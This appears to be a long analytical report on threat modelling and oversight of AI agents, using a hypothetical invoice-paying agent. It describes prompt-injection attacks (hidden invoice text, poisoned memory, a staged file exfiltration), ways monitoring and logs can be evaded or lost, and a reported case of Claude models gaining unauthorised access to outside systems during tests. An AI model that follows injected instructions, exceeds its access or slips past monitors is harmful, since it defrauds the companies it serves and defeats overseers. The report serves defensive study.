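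Averaging CVSS with AARS can lower the rating of a severe flaw. Reusing an old mandate has a CVSS score of 8.9, higher than that of the false catalogue text, but with a single agent its AARS is only 4.0, which brings the result down to 6.3, or "Medium". Even a flaw with the maximum CVSS score of 10 would get no more than 6.8 if its AARS were 4. A company with an invoice agent would care about how much money it could lose, and a thief with a stolen bank credential doesn't need the agent to be autonomous.

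One person had assigned the original scores, so the researchers asked eight others from universities and industry to rate 25 of the threats. All eight rated the same five, and each rated ten more from one of two sets. They rated the components of the score without calculating the total, so they couldn't just pick a band that seemed right. Their ratings produced the original band in 111 of 120 cases, and pairs of raters landed in the same band 92.3% of the time.

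Such figures can overstate agreement if most threats fall into one band, because raters would often agree by chance. The researchers therefore also used two statistics that correct for chance, on which 1 means perfect agreement. Gwet's AC2 was 0.984. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.802, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.520 to 0.978, so the real agreement could be fairly modest. The bands are also wide, so two people could score a threat at 4.0 and 6.9 and both call it "Medium".

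These results are still encouraging, given how easily one guess about likelihood changed the invoice agent's scores. They show that people can apply a detailed rubric consistently once someone has described the threat and the deployment. But the raters didn't have to find the threats themselves, and nobody yet knows whether a high AIVSS score predicts large losses.

### Three methods in one company

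Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, tried three methods on a real business system. It reads emails and PDF attachments from a company's customers and produces market reports, with language models doing part of the work. The researchers started from 337 papers, narrowed them down to eight and chose three methods from these:

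- The AI-as-a-Service framework lists STRIDE threats for each type of asset, such as data and models.
- ADMIn looks for attacks on datasets, models and inputs.
- ThreatFinderAI is a software tool that builds attack graphs using outside catalogues, including MITRE ATLAS.

MAESTRO wasn't among the eight, perhaps because the researchers searched an academic database in June 2025 and MAESTRO had appeared on a blog that February.

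The researchers applied the methods themselves and compared the results with OWASP's Top 10 for language-model applications. Nine of the ten categories applied to this system. The AI-as-a-Service framework covered three of them, and ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI covered four each. All three methods found leaks of sensitive information, poisoned data or models, and runaway resource use. The other two also found prompt injection, which the AI-as-a-Service framework missed even though the system's purpose is to read emails from outsiders.

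None of the methods found supply-chain weaknesses, unsafe handling of the model's output, leaks of the system prompt, misinformation or excessive agency. Excessive agency is arguably the most important of the five for agents, because it determines how much harm a fooled model can do.

The miss is understandable because all three methods were published in 2024 and concentrate on how an attacker could corrupt or steal what goes into a model. An analyst who follows them has little reason to ask what the model may do afterwards. MAESTRO's seventh layer and OWASP's agent catalogue both list tool misuse, so they might do better, but this study doesn't show whether they do.

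Seven members of the company's development team then read a report of the results and rated each method on seven aspects, including usefulness and effort. ThreatFinderAI came first on every aspect. One developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". All three methods got their lowest ratings for threats that depend on how people behave around the system, which fits with their failure to identify excessive agency as a threat.

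The developers hadn't used the methods, so their effort ratings are closer to expectations than to experience. The study also covers only one system, and the researchers decided which threats counted as matches. They left out unclear cases, which may have lowered the coverage figures a little. Nobody attacked the system to find out which threats were exploitable.

### People using STRIDE

Security methods missed threats long before AI agents existed. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (2015), Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen noted that nobody had yet measured STRIDE's cost or effectiveness. They had 57 master's students in computer science use it, and examined how many valid threats the students found per hour, how many of their threats were wrong and how many they missed. According to Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, the study concluded that STRIDE is relatively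 slow and tends to leave threats undiscovered. Experienced analysts might have missed fewer threats than the students did.

A later experiment, *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (2018), tested whether people do better when they examine pairs of interacting components instead of one component at a time. The question matters for layered frameworks because an analyst who looks at each part alone can also easily miss a cross-layer threat. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) found no significant difference between the approaches in how correct the threats were or how quickly people found them.

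In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, both groups found fewer threats of repudiation and elevation of privilege than of STRIDE's other four types. The home-monitoring system they analysed may have had fewer such threats, or people may be generally bad at spotting them. The study didn't measure missed threats, so there is no way to tell which. If people are bad at spotting elevation of privilege, that would be worrying, because it is the STRIDE category that best fits prompt injection.

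The number of threats found also doesn't show how important they are. In *Finding security threats that matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues compared STRIDE with eSTRIDE, a variant in which analysts first identify the valuable assets and then follow attack scenarios through the diagram. They observed 15 participants at two automotive organisations. In each organisation, one team used STRIDE and another used eSTRIDE on the same system. Participants found the same number of threats with both methods in the time available, but those using eSTRIDE found twice as many high-priority ones.

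With only four teams, the difference could be due to the people in them. Still, it suggests that the analyst of the invoice agent should start with the company's money and work back to the mailbox, which Schneider's scenario-first approach would also allow.

All these experiments took place in artificial or closely observed conditions. Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues wrote in *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (2024) that few studies had analysed how organisations apply threat modelling in practice.

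### Coverage and harm

A method prevents harm only if the analyst applies the right entry to the right part of the system, the team chooses a fix, and the fix works. If an analyst finds two thirds of the threats, the team fixes half of those, and each fix stops 85% of the attacks it targets, the company blocks about 28% of all attacks, assuming every threat is equally common.

A system can also be well protected when coverage is low. The payment service proposed for the invoice agent would stop a diverted payment whether the false account number came from an invoice, a poisoned note or an attack nobody had listed. A company with that control and a short threat list could be safer than one that listed every threat but couldn't afford any controls.

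*STRIDE-AI* (2026) reports the share of attacks that succeeded, a measure closer to actual harm. With its mitigations, this share fell from 80% to 15% overall. In one test, the model followed an emailed instruction to grant administrator rights and dump the user database. After the researchers wrapped the email's text in tags marking it as data, the model treated the same instruction as ordinary text.

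The mitigations cut the success rate of injections hidden in outside material from 75% to 10%. That is a large improvement, but if each attempt had an independent 10% chance, an attacker who sent ten emails would succeed at least once about 65% of the time. The test used one sandbox and a small model, Llama-3-8b. It measured how well the mitigations worked against known attacks, not whether the framework would have led an analyst to discover those attacks.

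### What a fair trial would measure

A fair trial needs a list of known flaws that doesn't come from the methods being tested. People outside the trial could plant flaws in a working invoice agent and record them, and a red team could add to the list any others it exploited. Teams of similar experience would then analyse the agent for the same number of hours. Some would use MAESTRO, some STRIDE with ASTRIDE's extra category, and some only OWASP's catalogue. Another group should have no method, because much of the benefit may come from spending a day thinking about what could go wrong.

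The organisers would record the share of known flaws that each team found, the potential loss from each flaw, the number of false alarms and the hours spent. They should count cross-layer flaws separately, because a layered framework ought to have the clearest advantage in finding them. Assigning several teams to each method would show how much the results depend on who applies it.

Even a careful answer key will be incomplete, but the overlap between teams gives a rough estimate of how many threats are missing. Suppose one team finds 30 real threats, another finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The first team found 18 of the second team's 24, or 75%. If it found the same share of all the threats, there are about 40. The teams found 36 between them, so about four remain. This estimate will be too low if both teams tend to miss the same threats, which is likely if they learned the same method.

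In the last stage, each team would choose fixes within the same budget, and attackers who hadn't seen the threat models would try to get money out of the agent. Automated tools like the ones Zhou and colleagues tested could carry out some of the attacks. The organisers would compare how much money the attackers diverted under each set of fixes, and how many honest invoices the fixes blocked.

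## Which records does oversight need, and why are they often missing?

The invoice agent's threat model lists what the company should watch for, such as a payment to an account that isn't in the supplier database. To spot such a payment, the company needs a record of the account number the agent sent to the payment tool. OpenTelemetry, the open standard for traces, leaves that number out by default.

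### The records an overseer would want

| Record | Question it answers | In the invoice system |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | What did somebody ask the agent to do? | The standing order to pay valid invoices |
| Model inputs and outputs | What had the model read, and how did it respond? | The text extracted from an invoice, hidden lines included |
| Visible reasoning | What explanation did the model give? | A remark that the supplier has changed banks |
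| Tool calls, with arguments and results | What did the agent try to do, and what came back? | The payment request, with its amount and account number |
| Memory changes | What will affect later runs, and where did it come from? | A note that a supplier needs no purchase order |
| Identity and permission | Which agent acted, for whom and with what authority? | The payment credential and the $10,000 limit |
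| Effects on other systems | What actually happened? | The bank's list of payments |

An investigator usually needs several of these records together. Suppose a supplier complains that its money never arrived. The bank's list shows a payment to an unfamiliar account, and the tool call shows that the agent supplied the account number, which rules out a mistake by the bank. The model's input shows whether the number came from an invoice or a saved note. If it appears in neither, the model probably made it up. Each fault needs a different repair, so without the model's input the company would not know what to fix.

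The record of a tool call can also differ from what the call did. If the bank makes a payment but its reply gets lost, the call looks like a failure and the agent may pay again. Only the bank's list of payments would show both.

Visible reasoning is the text a model writes while working through a problem before acting. It can reveal confusion or a suspicious plan, but it is probably the weakest evidence in the table, because a model's explanation may leave out what influenced its choice.

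### How an instrumented agent produces records

Instrumentation is code that makes software produce records as it runs. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI specify what an agent's records should contain and how to name each field, so that one monitoring tool can read traces from many kinds of agent. Three types of span would make up most of the invoice agent's trace. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* describes the agent span, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* describes the tool span.

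- An "invoke_agent" span covers the whole run. It holds the agent's name and version and an identifier for the conversation.
- A "chat" span covers each call to the model. It holds the model's name, the number of tokens in and out, and the reason the model stopped.
- An "execute_tool" span covers each tool call. It holds the tool's name and, if the call failed, the type of error.

Recording the instructions, the messages to and from the model, and the arguments and results of tool calls is optional. OpenTelemetry's guidance is not to record prompts and outputs by default because they are sensitive and often large. The default trace of the hidden-text attack would therefore look just like that of an honest payment, with a few model calls, a supplier lookup and a payment tool call that finished without an error.

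Developers can put the content in the spans, but then anyone with access to the traces can read it. For live systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting only a reference in the span. The vendor's engineers could then see timings and errors, while only a few investigators could open the invoices.

Turning on content capture would still leave gaps in two rows of the table. The agent span has fields for the agent's name and identifier but none for the credential or permission behind an action. Effects on other systems appear only if those systems keep compatible traces. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), an article from a database company, reports that when an agent calls a tool through the Model Context Protocol, the agent and the tool's server commonly produce separate traces with nothing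 connecting them. Under OpenTelemetry's newer conventions, the agent passes a trace identifier with its request, but this links the traces only if both sides support it. A bank is unlikely to join its internal traces to a customer's, so the company would have to match payments by amount, time and reference number.

Even a field that is present can mean different things in different systems. Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, notes that OpenAI's count of input tokens includes text cached from earlier calls, whereas Anthropic's count excludes it. The OpenTelemetry convention calls for the full total. If a developer copies Anthropic's number unchanged, an overseer comparing two agents could wrongly conclude that one had read far less than the other.

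The conventions are also unfinished. A working group started on them in April 2024, and in June 2026 the project moved them to their own repository, where the old page, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, now directs readers. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article for the gateway company TrueFoundry, found that the new repository had no official release by 21 August. According to Holloran, everything in it still had "Development" status on 4 December, which means that field names can change. The setting that turns on content recording has apparently been renamed too, since Greptime gave one name for it in May and Holloran gave another in December. A team that upgrades its software should check that its traces still contain what it expects.

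### What MI9 adds

Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, propose a more ambitious set of records. MI9 is a framework for governing agents as they run, written mainly by researchers at the bank Barclays. It can also intervene when an agent breaks a rule, but it depends on its telemetry schema, which extends OpenTelemetry with events in three groups:

- Cognitive events record changes inside the agent, such as starting a plan, setting a goal or reading from memory.
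- Action events record what the agent does to its surroundings, such as calling a tool or requesting authorisation.
- Coordination events record dealings with people and other agents, such as sending a message, starting a helper agent or escalating to a human.

Every event also carries the agent's identity, its risk tier and the policy that applies to it, which helps with identity records, an area OpenTelemetry covers poorly. For the invoice agent, a useful pattern might be a memory read followed by a payment with no purchase-order lookup in between. OpenTelemetry has since narrowed the difference by adding planning and memory operations to its conventions.

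To get these events, a company has to write an adapter for each agent framework, and the adapter can pass on only what the framework exposes. The MI9 paper lists what several popular frameworks are expected to expose.

| Framework | Events that MI9 would capture |
|---|---|
| LangChain | Tool calls, the execution of each chain of steps, limited cognitive events |
| AutoGen | Messages and coordination between agents |
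| LangGraph | Moves from one workflow step to the next, decision points |
| LlamaIndex | Document retrieval and the decisions about it |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Function calls, handoffs between agents, exchanges with the model |

The body of the paper describes LangChain more favourably, calling its monitoring comprehensive. The paper's list shows full coverage only for a framework that a company builds itself, with events added at every decision point.

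Wang and colleagues tested MI9 on 1,033 synthetic scenarios and report that it detected 99.8% of violations. OpenTelemetry combined with a policy checker detected 94.0%, and the commercial tool LangSmith with the same checker detected 68.5%. They attribute LangSmith's low score to its lack of cognitive events, where they think most violations begin. But the OpenTelemetry setup also lacked cognitive events and still detected 94.0%, so most of the violations must have been detectable without them.

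The extra events helped more with explaining violations. MI9 gave a full chain from reasoning to outcome for 82% of the violations it detected, compared with 45% for OpenTelemetry. That fits the invoice example, where the tool call shows the wrong account and the model's input explains it.

All these figures probably overstate MI9's performance. A language model wrote the traces, so every change of goal appeared as a distinct event, whereas a real agent may change goals without its software producing any event. Language models also produced the governance logs and scored the results.

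### How records go missing

Instrumenting a framework is slow work. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) explains that developers have to find suitable places to attach to the framework, map its operations to the conventions, test the result and maintain it as the framework changes. The project has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of this, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

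The company with the invoice agent can't instrument it because the agent runs on the vendor's servers. The vendor may keep full traces for its own debugging and give customers only a list of completed payments. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that agents built on opaque services can hide the steps that MI9 is supposed to monitor. The company probably has its best chance of getting access to the traces before it signs the contract.

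Employees may also use agents that nobody has registered. For example, someone in the finance team might connect a personal assistant agent to the invoice mailbox without telling anyone. Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026), in *Traccia*, a paper on a commercial governance platform, call such systems "shadow AI" and count them among the serious threats that current tools fail to address. The records look complete to an overseer because every registered agent has a trace and nothing shows that an unregistered one exists.

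Even a well-instrumented agent can start a program outside its framework, and the trace then shows only the command that started it. OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add their own instrumentation for tools that automatic instrumentation misses, but they can't do this in advance for a script that the agent writes during the run. Records from the operating system or the network can fill some of this gap.

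The model's reasoning may be unavailable because some providers keep it private or return only a summary. Version 1.41 of OpenTelemetry's conventions added a count of reasoning tokens, so a trace may show that the model produced thousands of tokens of reasoning before a payment but contain none of the text. Wang stresses in a TrueFoundry article that the conventions can't expose hidden reasoning, even if a developer applies them fully.

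Companies also discard records to save money. Many keep only a sample of their traces and delete it after a few weeks. Short retention makes it especially hard to investigate poisoned memory. If an attacker planted a false note in an agent's memory in March and the first bad payment went out in June, a company that deletes traces after 30 days could find the note but not the email it came from.

Privacy is a better reason to record less. Holloran notes that a tracing vendor probably has looser access controls than the company's own database. Storing content separately from the traces helps, but the company may delete the content first, which leaves an investigator with references to files that no longer exist.

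Finally, records can disappear through tampering or an outage. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* lists log tampering, gaps in traces and incomplete attribution among the threats to an audit system. The toolkit's defences include a hash chain, in which each log entry contains a short fingerprint computed from the entry before it. If somebody edits an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The chain can't reveal an event that the agent never logged. An attacker who controls the whole log could also hide an edit by rebuilding the chain from the altered entry onwards, unless the company keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint elsewhere.

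Outages can be just as hard to notice. OpenTelemetry's *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal* (2026) describes a workflow in which one transfer silently drops events while every service stays available and error rates stay low. An empty dashboard looks the same whether nothing happened or the reporting stopped. Microsoft warns of a similar mistake at installation, when a developer imports the governance software but never configures its policies, so the agent only appears to be under control.

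### Random loss and unseen channels

Some of these causes remove events at random, while others hide every event of one kind. An overseer can allow for random loss, but running the agent longer won't reveal activity on a channel that nobody records.

Suppose the vendor keeps a random 10% of the invoice agent's traces. If hidden text diverts one payment, there is a 90% chance that the company has no trace of it. If the same trick diverts 20 payments, the chance of having at least one trace is

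1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

The company can also estimate totals. If it found five bad payments in the sample, it would estimate about fifty overall, although with so few cases the true number could easily be half or double that.

Now suppose the agent sends some payments through a script that bypasses the payment tool, and the traces cover only the tool. None of these payments will appear in the traces, however many there are, even if the company keeps all the traces instead of 10%. The sample might even be misleading, because a long run of clean traces would make the company more confident about an agent that was misbehaving somewhere else.

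Records that seem to be lost at random may not be. OpenTelemetry's conventions let a sampler decide at the start of a trace whether to keep it, using details such as the operation, provider and model. None of these details shows whether the run will end in a fraudulent payment, so this kind of sampling is reasonably neutral. But a company that keeps only failed or slow runs would systematically discard records of the hidden-text attack, because it ends in a quick, successful payment.

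Size limits can have a similar effect. OpenTelemetry lets software shorten long messages when recording them. If the software keeps only the beginning, it will lose any instructions at the bottom of an invoice, where human attackers have often put them. An attacker could make this more likely by sending a longer invoice. A flood of junk invoices could also overload the logging system and cause an outage during an attack, when the company most needs the records.

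### How common are the gaps?

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many deployed agents lack each kind of record. Naik and colleagues give no figure for unregistered agents. Missing content is probably common, because OpenTelemetry's instrumentation doesn't record prompts or tool arguments by default, but it is unknown how many teams keep that setting.

A company can overlook records it already has, as Anthropic did in 2026. Its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfiguration connected the tests to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The AI agent it used to find the relevant transcripts missed a set from tests that also had internet access. Staff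 discovered this set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident in it, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious. The wider search is reassuring, but Claude would have missed any incident that the initial scan didn't flag. The case also can't show how often other companies overlook incidents, and few have hundreds of millions of transcripts to search.

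### METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring

A company's customers and regulators usually can't inspect its monitoring, so they rely on the company's description or on an outside reviewer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers didn't intend, was low, partly because the company would probably prevent the harm. An appendix describes how Anthropic monitors its staff's use of the models, with automated reviews afterwards and controls that block some actions.

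For METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge its description of the monitoring but couldn't test the monitoring itself.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and expect different terms for future ones. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing. METR says its conclusions didn't change during Anthropic's review of the text.

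METR had much more access for its next assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, which covered the risks from AI that automates AI research. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data and a private version of its report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to reveal whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

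### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

European law requires some companies to keep logs. Three articles of the EU AI Act set the main duties, which apply only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

- Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risky situations and monitor the system in use.
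- Article 19 requires the provider, meaning the company that supplies the system, to keep the logs that are under its control for at least six months.
- Article 26(6) requires the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, to do the same with the logs under its own control.

An agent that screens job applicants would be high-risk because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but one that pays invoices probably isn't.

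The Act as passed in 2024 set a starting date of 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. A company planning around these dates should first check which are in force.

If a vendor hosts the agent and holds all the traces, the phrase "under its control" puts the duty to keep them mainly on the vendor, and the customer may meet its own duty while holding almost nothing. Article 12 doesn't list the fields a log must contain, except for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, so it is unclear whether a trace without tool arguments would be enough.

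Vendors have begun to sell software for meeting these duties. Naik and colleagues describe how their platform turns OpenTelemetry traces into evidence packages matched to Articles 12, 19 and 26(6), with fingerprints that reveal later changes. Such a package could save an auditor time, but matching a trace to an article doesn't prove that the trace meets the article's requirements. The six-month minimum may also be too short for an agent with long-term memory.

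## What can be seen from outside an agent that reports nothing?

An agent that keeps no logs still has to go through the operating system to open a file, a provider to use a rented model, and a bank to pay a supplier. Anyone who controls one of these points can record what passes through it, even if the agent's developers never planned for monitoring.

How much an overseer can record depends mostly on where the agent runs. If the company ran its invoice agent on its own server, it could install monitoring software and watch the whole machine. But the vendor hosts the agent, so the company can record activity only at the systems the agent contacts, such as the supplier database, the payment service and the bank.

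### Boundary tracing

Boundary tracing observes an agent from outside its code, where it interacts with the operating system and the network. Zheng and colleagues built AgentSight to do this. They reasoned that developers often rewrite agent frameworks, whereas system calls and network protocols change slowly, so a monitor attached at that level should need fewer repairs.

AgentSight uses eBPF, a facility for running small programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. An administrator attaches each program to an event, such as the opening of a file, and the program runs every time that event occurs. The kernel loads a program only after verifying that it will finish and will use memory safely, so eBPF is less likely to crash a server than older ways of adding code to the kernel. It also works on agents that are already running, without modifying them.

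AgentSight turns these events into a trace in five steps.

1. It reads the model traffic. An agent encrypts its prompts before sending them to the model provider, usually with a standard software library such as OpenSSL. AgentSight attaches probes to the library's functions for sending and receiving, where the text is not yet encrypted or is already decrypted. Responses often arrive in fragments, which AgentSight puts back together.
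2. It records actions. Probes in the kernel note which programs start, which files they open and which network addresses they connect to.
3. It discards unrelated events. AgentSight keeps a family tree of the programs that the agent started, the programs that those started, and so on. It ignores everything else on the machine.
4. It joins the model traffic to the actions, using three signals. One is ancestry, meaning that the program belongs to the agent's family tree. Another is timing, meaning that the action came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model response. The third is matching arguments, where a filename, web address or command in the response also appears in a system call.
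5. It sends the joined trace to another language model, with instructions to act as a security analyst. That model returns an explanation and a confidence score.

Suppose the invoice agent did run on the company's server and received a model response with an instruction to run a script called pay_batch.py. A fifth of a second later, the agent started a program with that filename as its argument, and the program connected to the bank. All three signals are consistent, so the response very probably caused the connection.

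Suppose the script waits ten minutes before it connects. Ancestry still ties the connection to the agent, but the timing signal is lost, and the agent may have received dozens of other responses in the meantime. If several of them mentioned the same script, matching arguments wouldn't show which one was responsible. Zheng and colleagues write that the three signals together establish causes definitively, which seems too strong because two of the three are only clues.

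### Tests of AgentSight

Zheng and colleagues measured how much AgentSight slows an agent down by having Anthropic's Claude Code study a code repository, write scripts and compile a repository. They ran each task three times with AgentSight and three times without. AgentSight added 3.4%, 4.9% and 0.4% to the running times, an average of 2.9%. Three runs aren't many, given that the 4.9% comes from a difference of 1.1 seconds and a model's response time can easily vary by that much.

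AgentSight was also tested on one staged prompt injection. A coding agent had to build a program, and the program's instructions sent the agent to a web page containing hidden text. The text got the agent to read a system file and send it to an outside server, as if this were part of the build. AgentSight recorded the whole chain and merged its 521 events into 37. The second language model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its stated goal and gave a high score for an attack.

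Merging the events is useful because a person can read 37 of them in a few minutes, but it doesn't show how accurately AgentSight detects attacks. The researchers designed this attack and knew it was in the trace. The paper does not report how many attacks AgentSight missed or how many honest sessions it flagged, which the researchers would have had to measure by recording many sessions of each kind.

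The other two demonstrations concerned faults rather than attacks. In one, a research agent kept calling a search tool with the same incorrect arguments, and AgentSight identified the loop. In the other, six coding agents working on one project sometimes delayed each other by locking files. That trace had 3,153 events even after merging, too many to read by hand, so an overseer would depend on the second model's summary. That model also reads text that an attacker may have written, so hidden instructions could mislead it just as they mislead the agent.

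### Effects that come later

AgentSight would probably miss a script that an agent writes and schedules to run every night. The operating system's scheduler starts the script, so it isn't a descendant of the agent's process, and it runs hours after the model response that led to it.

Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, deal with this by labelling the things an agent touches. AgentLoupe also uses eBPF to read model traffic at the encryption library. When it detects a new prompt, it assigns the exchange a number, which then spreads as a label:

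- A program that the agent starts inherits the agent's label.
- A file gets the label when a labelled program writes to it.
- Any program that later opens or runs that file gets the label too, even if the agent stopped long ago.
- Sockets, the endpoints of network connections, pick up labels from programs that send data and pass them to programs that receive it.

This would help with the false note about a supplier. If the invoice agent kept each note in its own file on the company's server, AgentLoupe could connect Tuesday's bad payment to the model exchange that produced the note on Monday. It would help less if all the notes were in one database file, because every run that opened the database would seem related to whichever exchange had last changed it.

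Labels can also spread too far. If an agent edits a widely used settings file, every program that reads the file may get the agent's label. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label with each independent prompt and recording a link to the old one. An investigator can still follow the link, but the two exchanges remain separate.

Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe on two attacks. In the first, an agent created a scheduled task that later opened a network connection for an attacker. AgentLoupe logged 165 entries across five model exchanges and traced the connection back to the original request. In the second, an agent wrote a harmful instruction into a file of standing guidance. A new session read the file and ran an unauthorised command when the user made an ordinary request. AgentLoupe logged 126 entries and linked the two sessions through the file.

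A language model reviewed both traces and reported an attack in each, with confidence scores of 0.95 and 0.90. These are the model's own estimates, and nobody has checked how often it is right when it gives such a score. Bao and colleagues acknowledge they haven't measured how often AgentLoupe creates false links or misses real ones. They also write that AgentSight couldn't have traced either attack. They appear to infer this from AgentSight's design, since they list a direct comparison on such attacks as future work, but the inference is convincing.

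They did compare the two tools' overhead, on tasks similar to those in the AgentSight paper and with five runs of each.

| Task | AgentSight, measured by Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, measured by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying a repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| Average | 2.9% | 2.9% | 6.7% |

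The two averages for AgentSight agree, although the figures for individual tasks don't. AgentLoupe has higher overhead mainly because it passes labels around. With labelling turned off, its overhead on the three tasks was 1.7%, 3.1% and −0.1%. Monitoring can't really make a computer faster, so the negative figure must be noise, and the other figures probably contain similar errors.

A simpler design omits the prompts. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu et al., 2026) uses eBPF to mark every program and file that descends from an agent's activity. The mark shows that an agent was involved, but not which request caused the activity. In the paper's test, an agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated program on the same machine then read it. Langfuse, which records what an agent's own software reports, could not follow the file after it left the agent. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole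 chain in 30 of 30 runs for both versions of the tool on each of two types of computer, with an overhead of 0.2% to 3.5%.

That shows the tool is consistent on one scripted scenario, but Cui and colleagues describe several ways it could go wrong on others. Some methods of reading and writing files bypass its probes. It also marks a parent program whenever a marked child finishes, even if the parent ignored the child's output, which can create false links. The marks on files disappear when the machine restarts or runs short of memory, so they will probably be gone if an attacker plants a false note and waits a few months. AgentLoupe keeps its labels in the kernel's memory as well, so it presumably has the same weakness.

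### Where the probes fall short

Encryption libraries complicate monitoring an agent from outside. By default, AgentSight's probes attach to the copy of the library that programs on a machine share. According to AgentSight's documentation, some agents, including Claude Code and Gemini CLI, have their own copy built in, so the probes have nothing to attach to. AgentSight can now find the built-in copy if an administrator launches the agent through AgentSight. To monitor a Claude Code session that is already running, the administrator has to supply the location of the Claude Code program.

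If an agent used a library that AgentSight didn't support, the kernel probes would still record programs, files and connections. But AgentSight would miss the prompts and responses, so it couldn't compare the responses with the agent's actions. The same gap could occur if the model ran on the same machine as the agent and the two communicated without encryption.

The kernel can also produce events faster than a recorder can store them. *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-source systems for reconstructing what happened on a computer, using heavy workloads of 50,000 connections, files or programs each. The four systems that build a graph of causes and effects as they record lost 90% to 100% of events in most workloads. The fifth, eAudit, lost none, but it saves a raw list of events that somebody still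 has to turn into a graph.

None of the five was made for agents. AgentSight may lose fewer events because it discards unrelated ones early, but Zheng and colleagues don't report how many it loses.

A record can be wrong as well as incomplete. Many recorders copy a system call's arguments, such as a filename, when a program makes the request. A hostile program can sometimes change those arguments before the kernel acts on them, so the log shows a harmless file when the program opened a different one. Houssel and colleagues found that 69% of Linux system calls accept at least one argument that is vulnerable to this. They favour recording later, when the kernel has made its own copy of the arguments and is checking whether to allow the request. AgentSight attaches some of its probes to the system calls themselves, so it may be vulnerable.

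All of this requires administrator rights on the machine. According to its newer documentation, AgentSight can summarise saved Codex and Claude sessions without such rights, but those summaries come from the agents' own records. An agent with administrator rights might be able to remove the probes, so it would be unwise to rely on eBPF to watch one. Cui and colleagues assume that the agent hasn't gained control of the kernel, and any tool of this type needs a similar assumption.

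Error rates for kernel monitoring can be measured. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that judges a coding agent's commands from system calls and intercepted network requests. The system blocked all 344 attacks within its scope, which excluded background processes and databases, and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 honest runs (4.7%).

### Gateways, proxies and the services at the other end

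A company whose agent runs on somebody else's server can't use probes, so it can observe the agent only through the systems that carry its traffic, issue its credentials or execute its requests.

| Record | What it shows | What it misses | Who must control it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model gateway | Prompts, responses and the tool calls that the model requests | What the agent's software did with each response | Whoever decides where the agent sends its model traffic |
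| Tool gateway | Tool calls, with arguments and results | Shell commands, and tools that the agent reaches directly | Whoever can make the tools refuse other callers |
| Outbound network proxy | Destinations, times and amounts of data | Anything that stays on the machine, and usually the contents | Whoever runs the agent's network |
| Credential issuer's log | Which agent obtained access to what, and when | What the agent did with the access | Whoever manages accounts and permissions |
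| Service log | The requests that one service received and carried out | The agent's reasons, and its activity elsewhere | The owner of the service |

A model gateway's log includes the results of tools that ran on the agent's own machine, because tool outputs go into the next prompt. But the log contains only what the harness passed on. If a script uploaded a file and then printed "done", the logged result would be "done", with no mention of the upload.

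*Why eBPF Is Useful for Watching and Sandboxing AI Agents*, an article from the network security company Tigera, recommends using eBPF and a gateway together. eBPF probes can show which files and addresses an agent touches, including attempts to bypass the model gateway. A gateway that decrypts the traffic can examine what the prompts mean and remove sensitive parts before they leave. Tigera sells products in this area, but dividing the work this way makes sense because a gateway is better placed to change a prompt than probes on the encryption library, like AgentSight's, which can copy one.

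Tool gateways, which are now common products, connect an agent to many tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol and present the tools as if they came from one place. *GatewayBench* (2026) compares seven gateways, including Amazon's AgentCore and the open-source LiteLLM. It covers how each one handles two tools with the same name. This matters for oversight because a log entry for "send_payment" is ambiguous if two servers offer a tool with that name.

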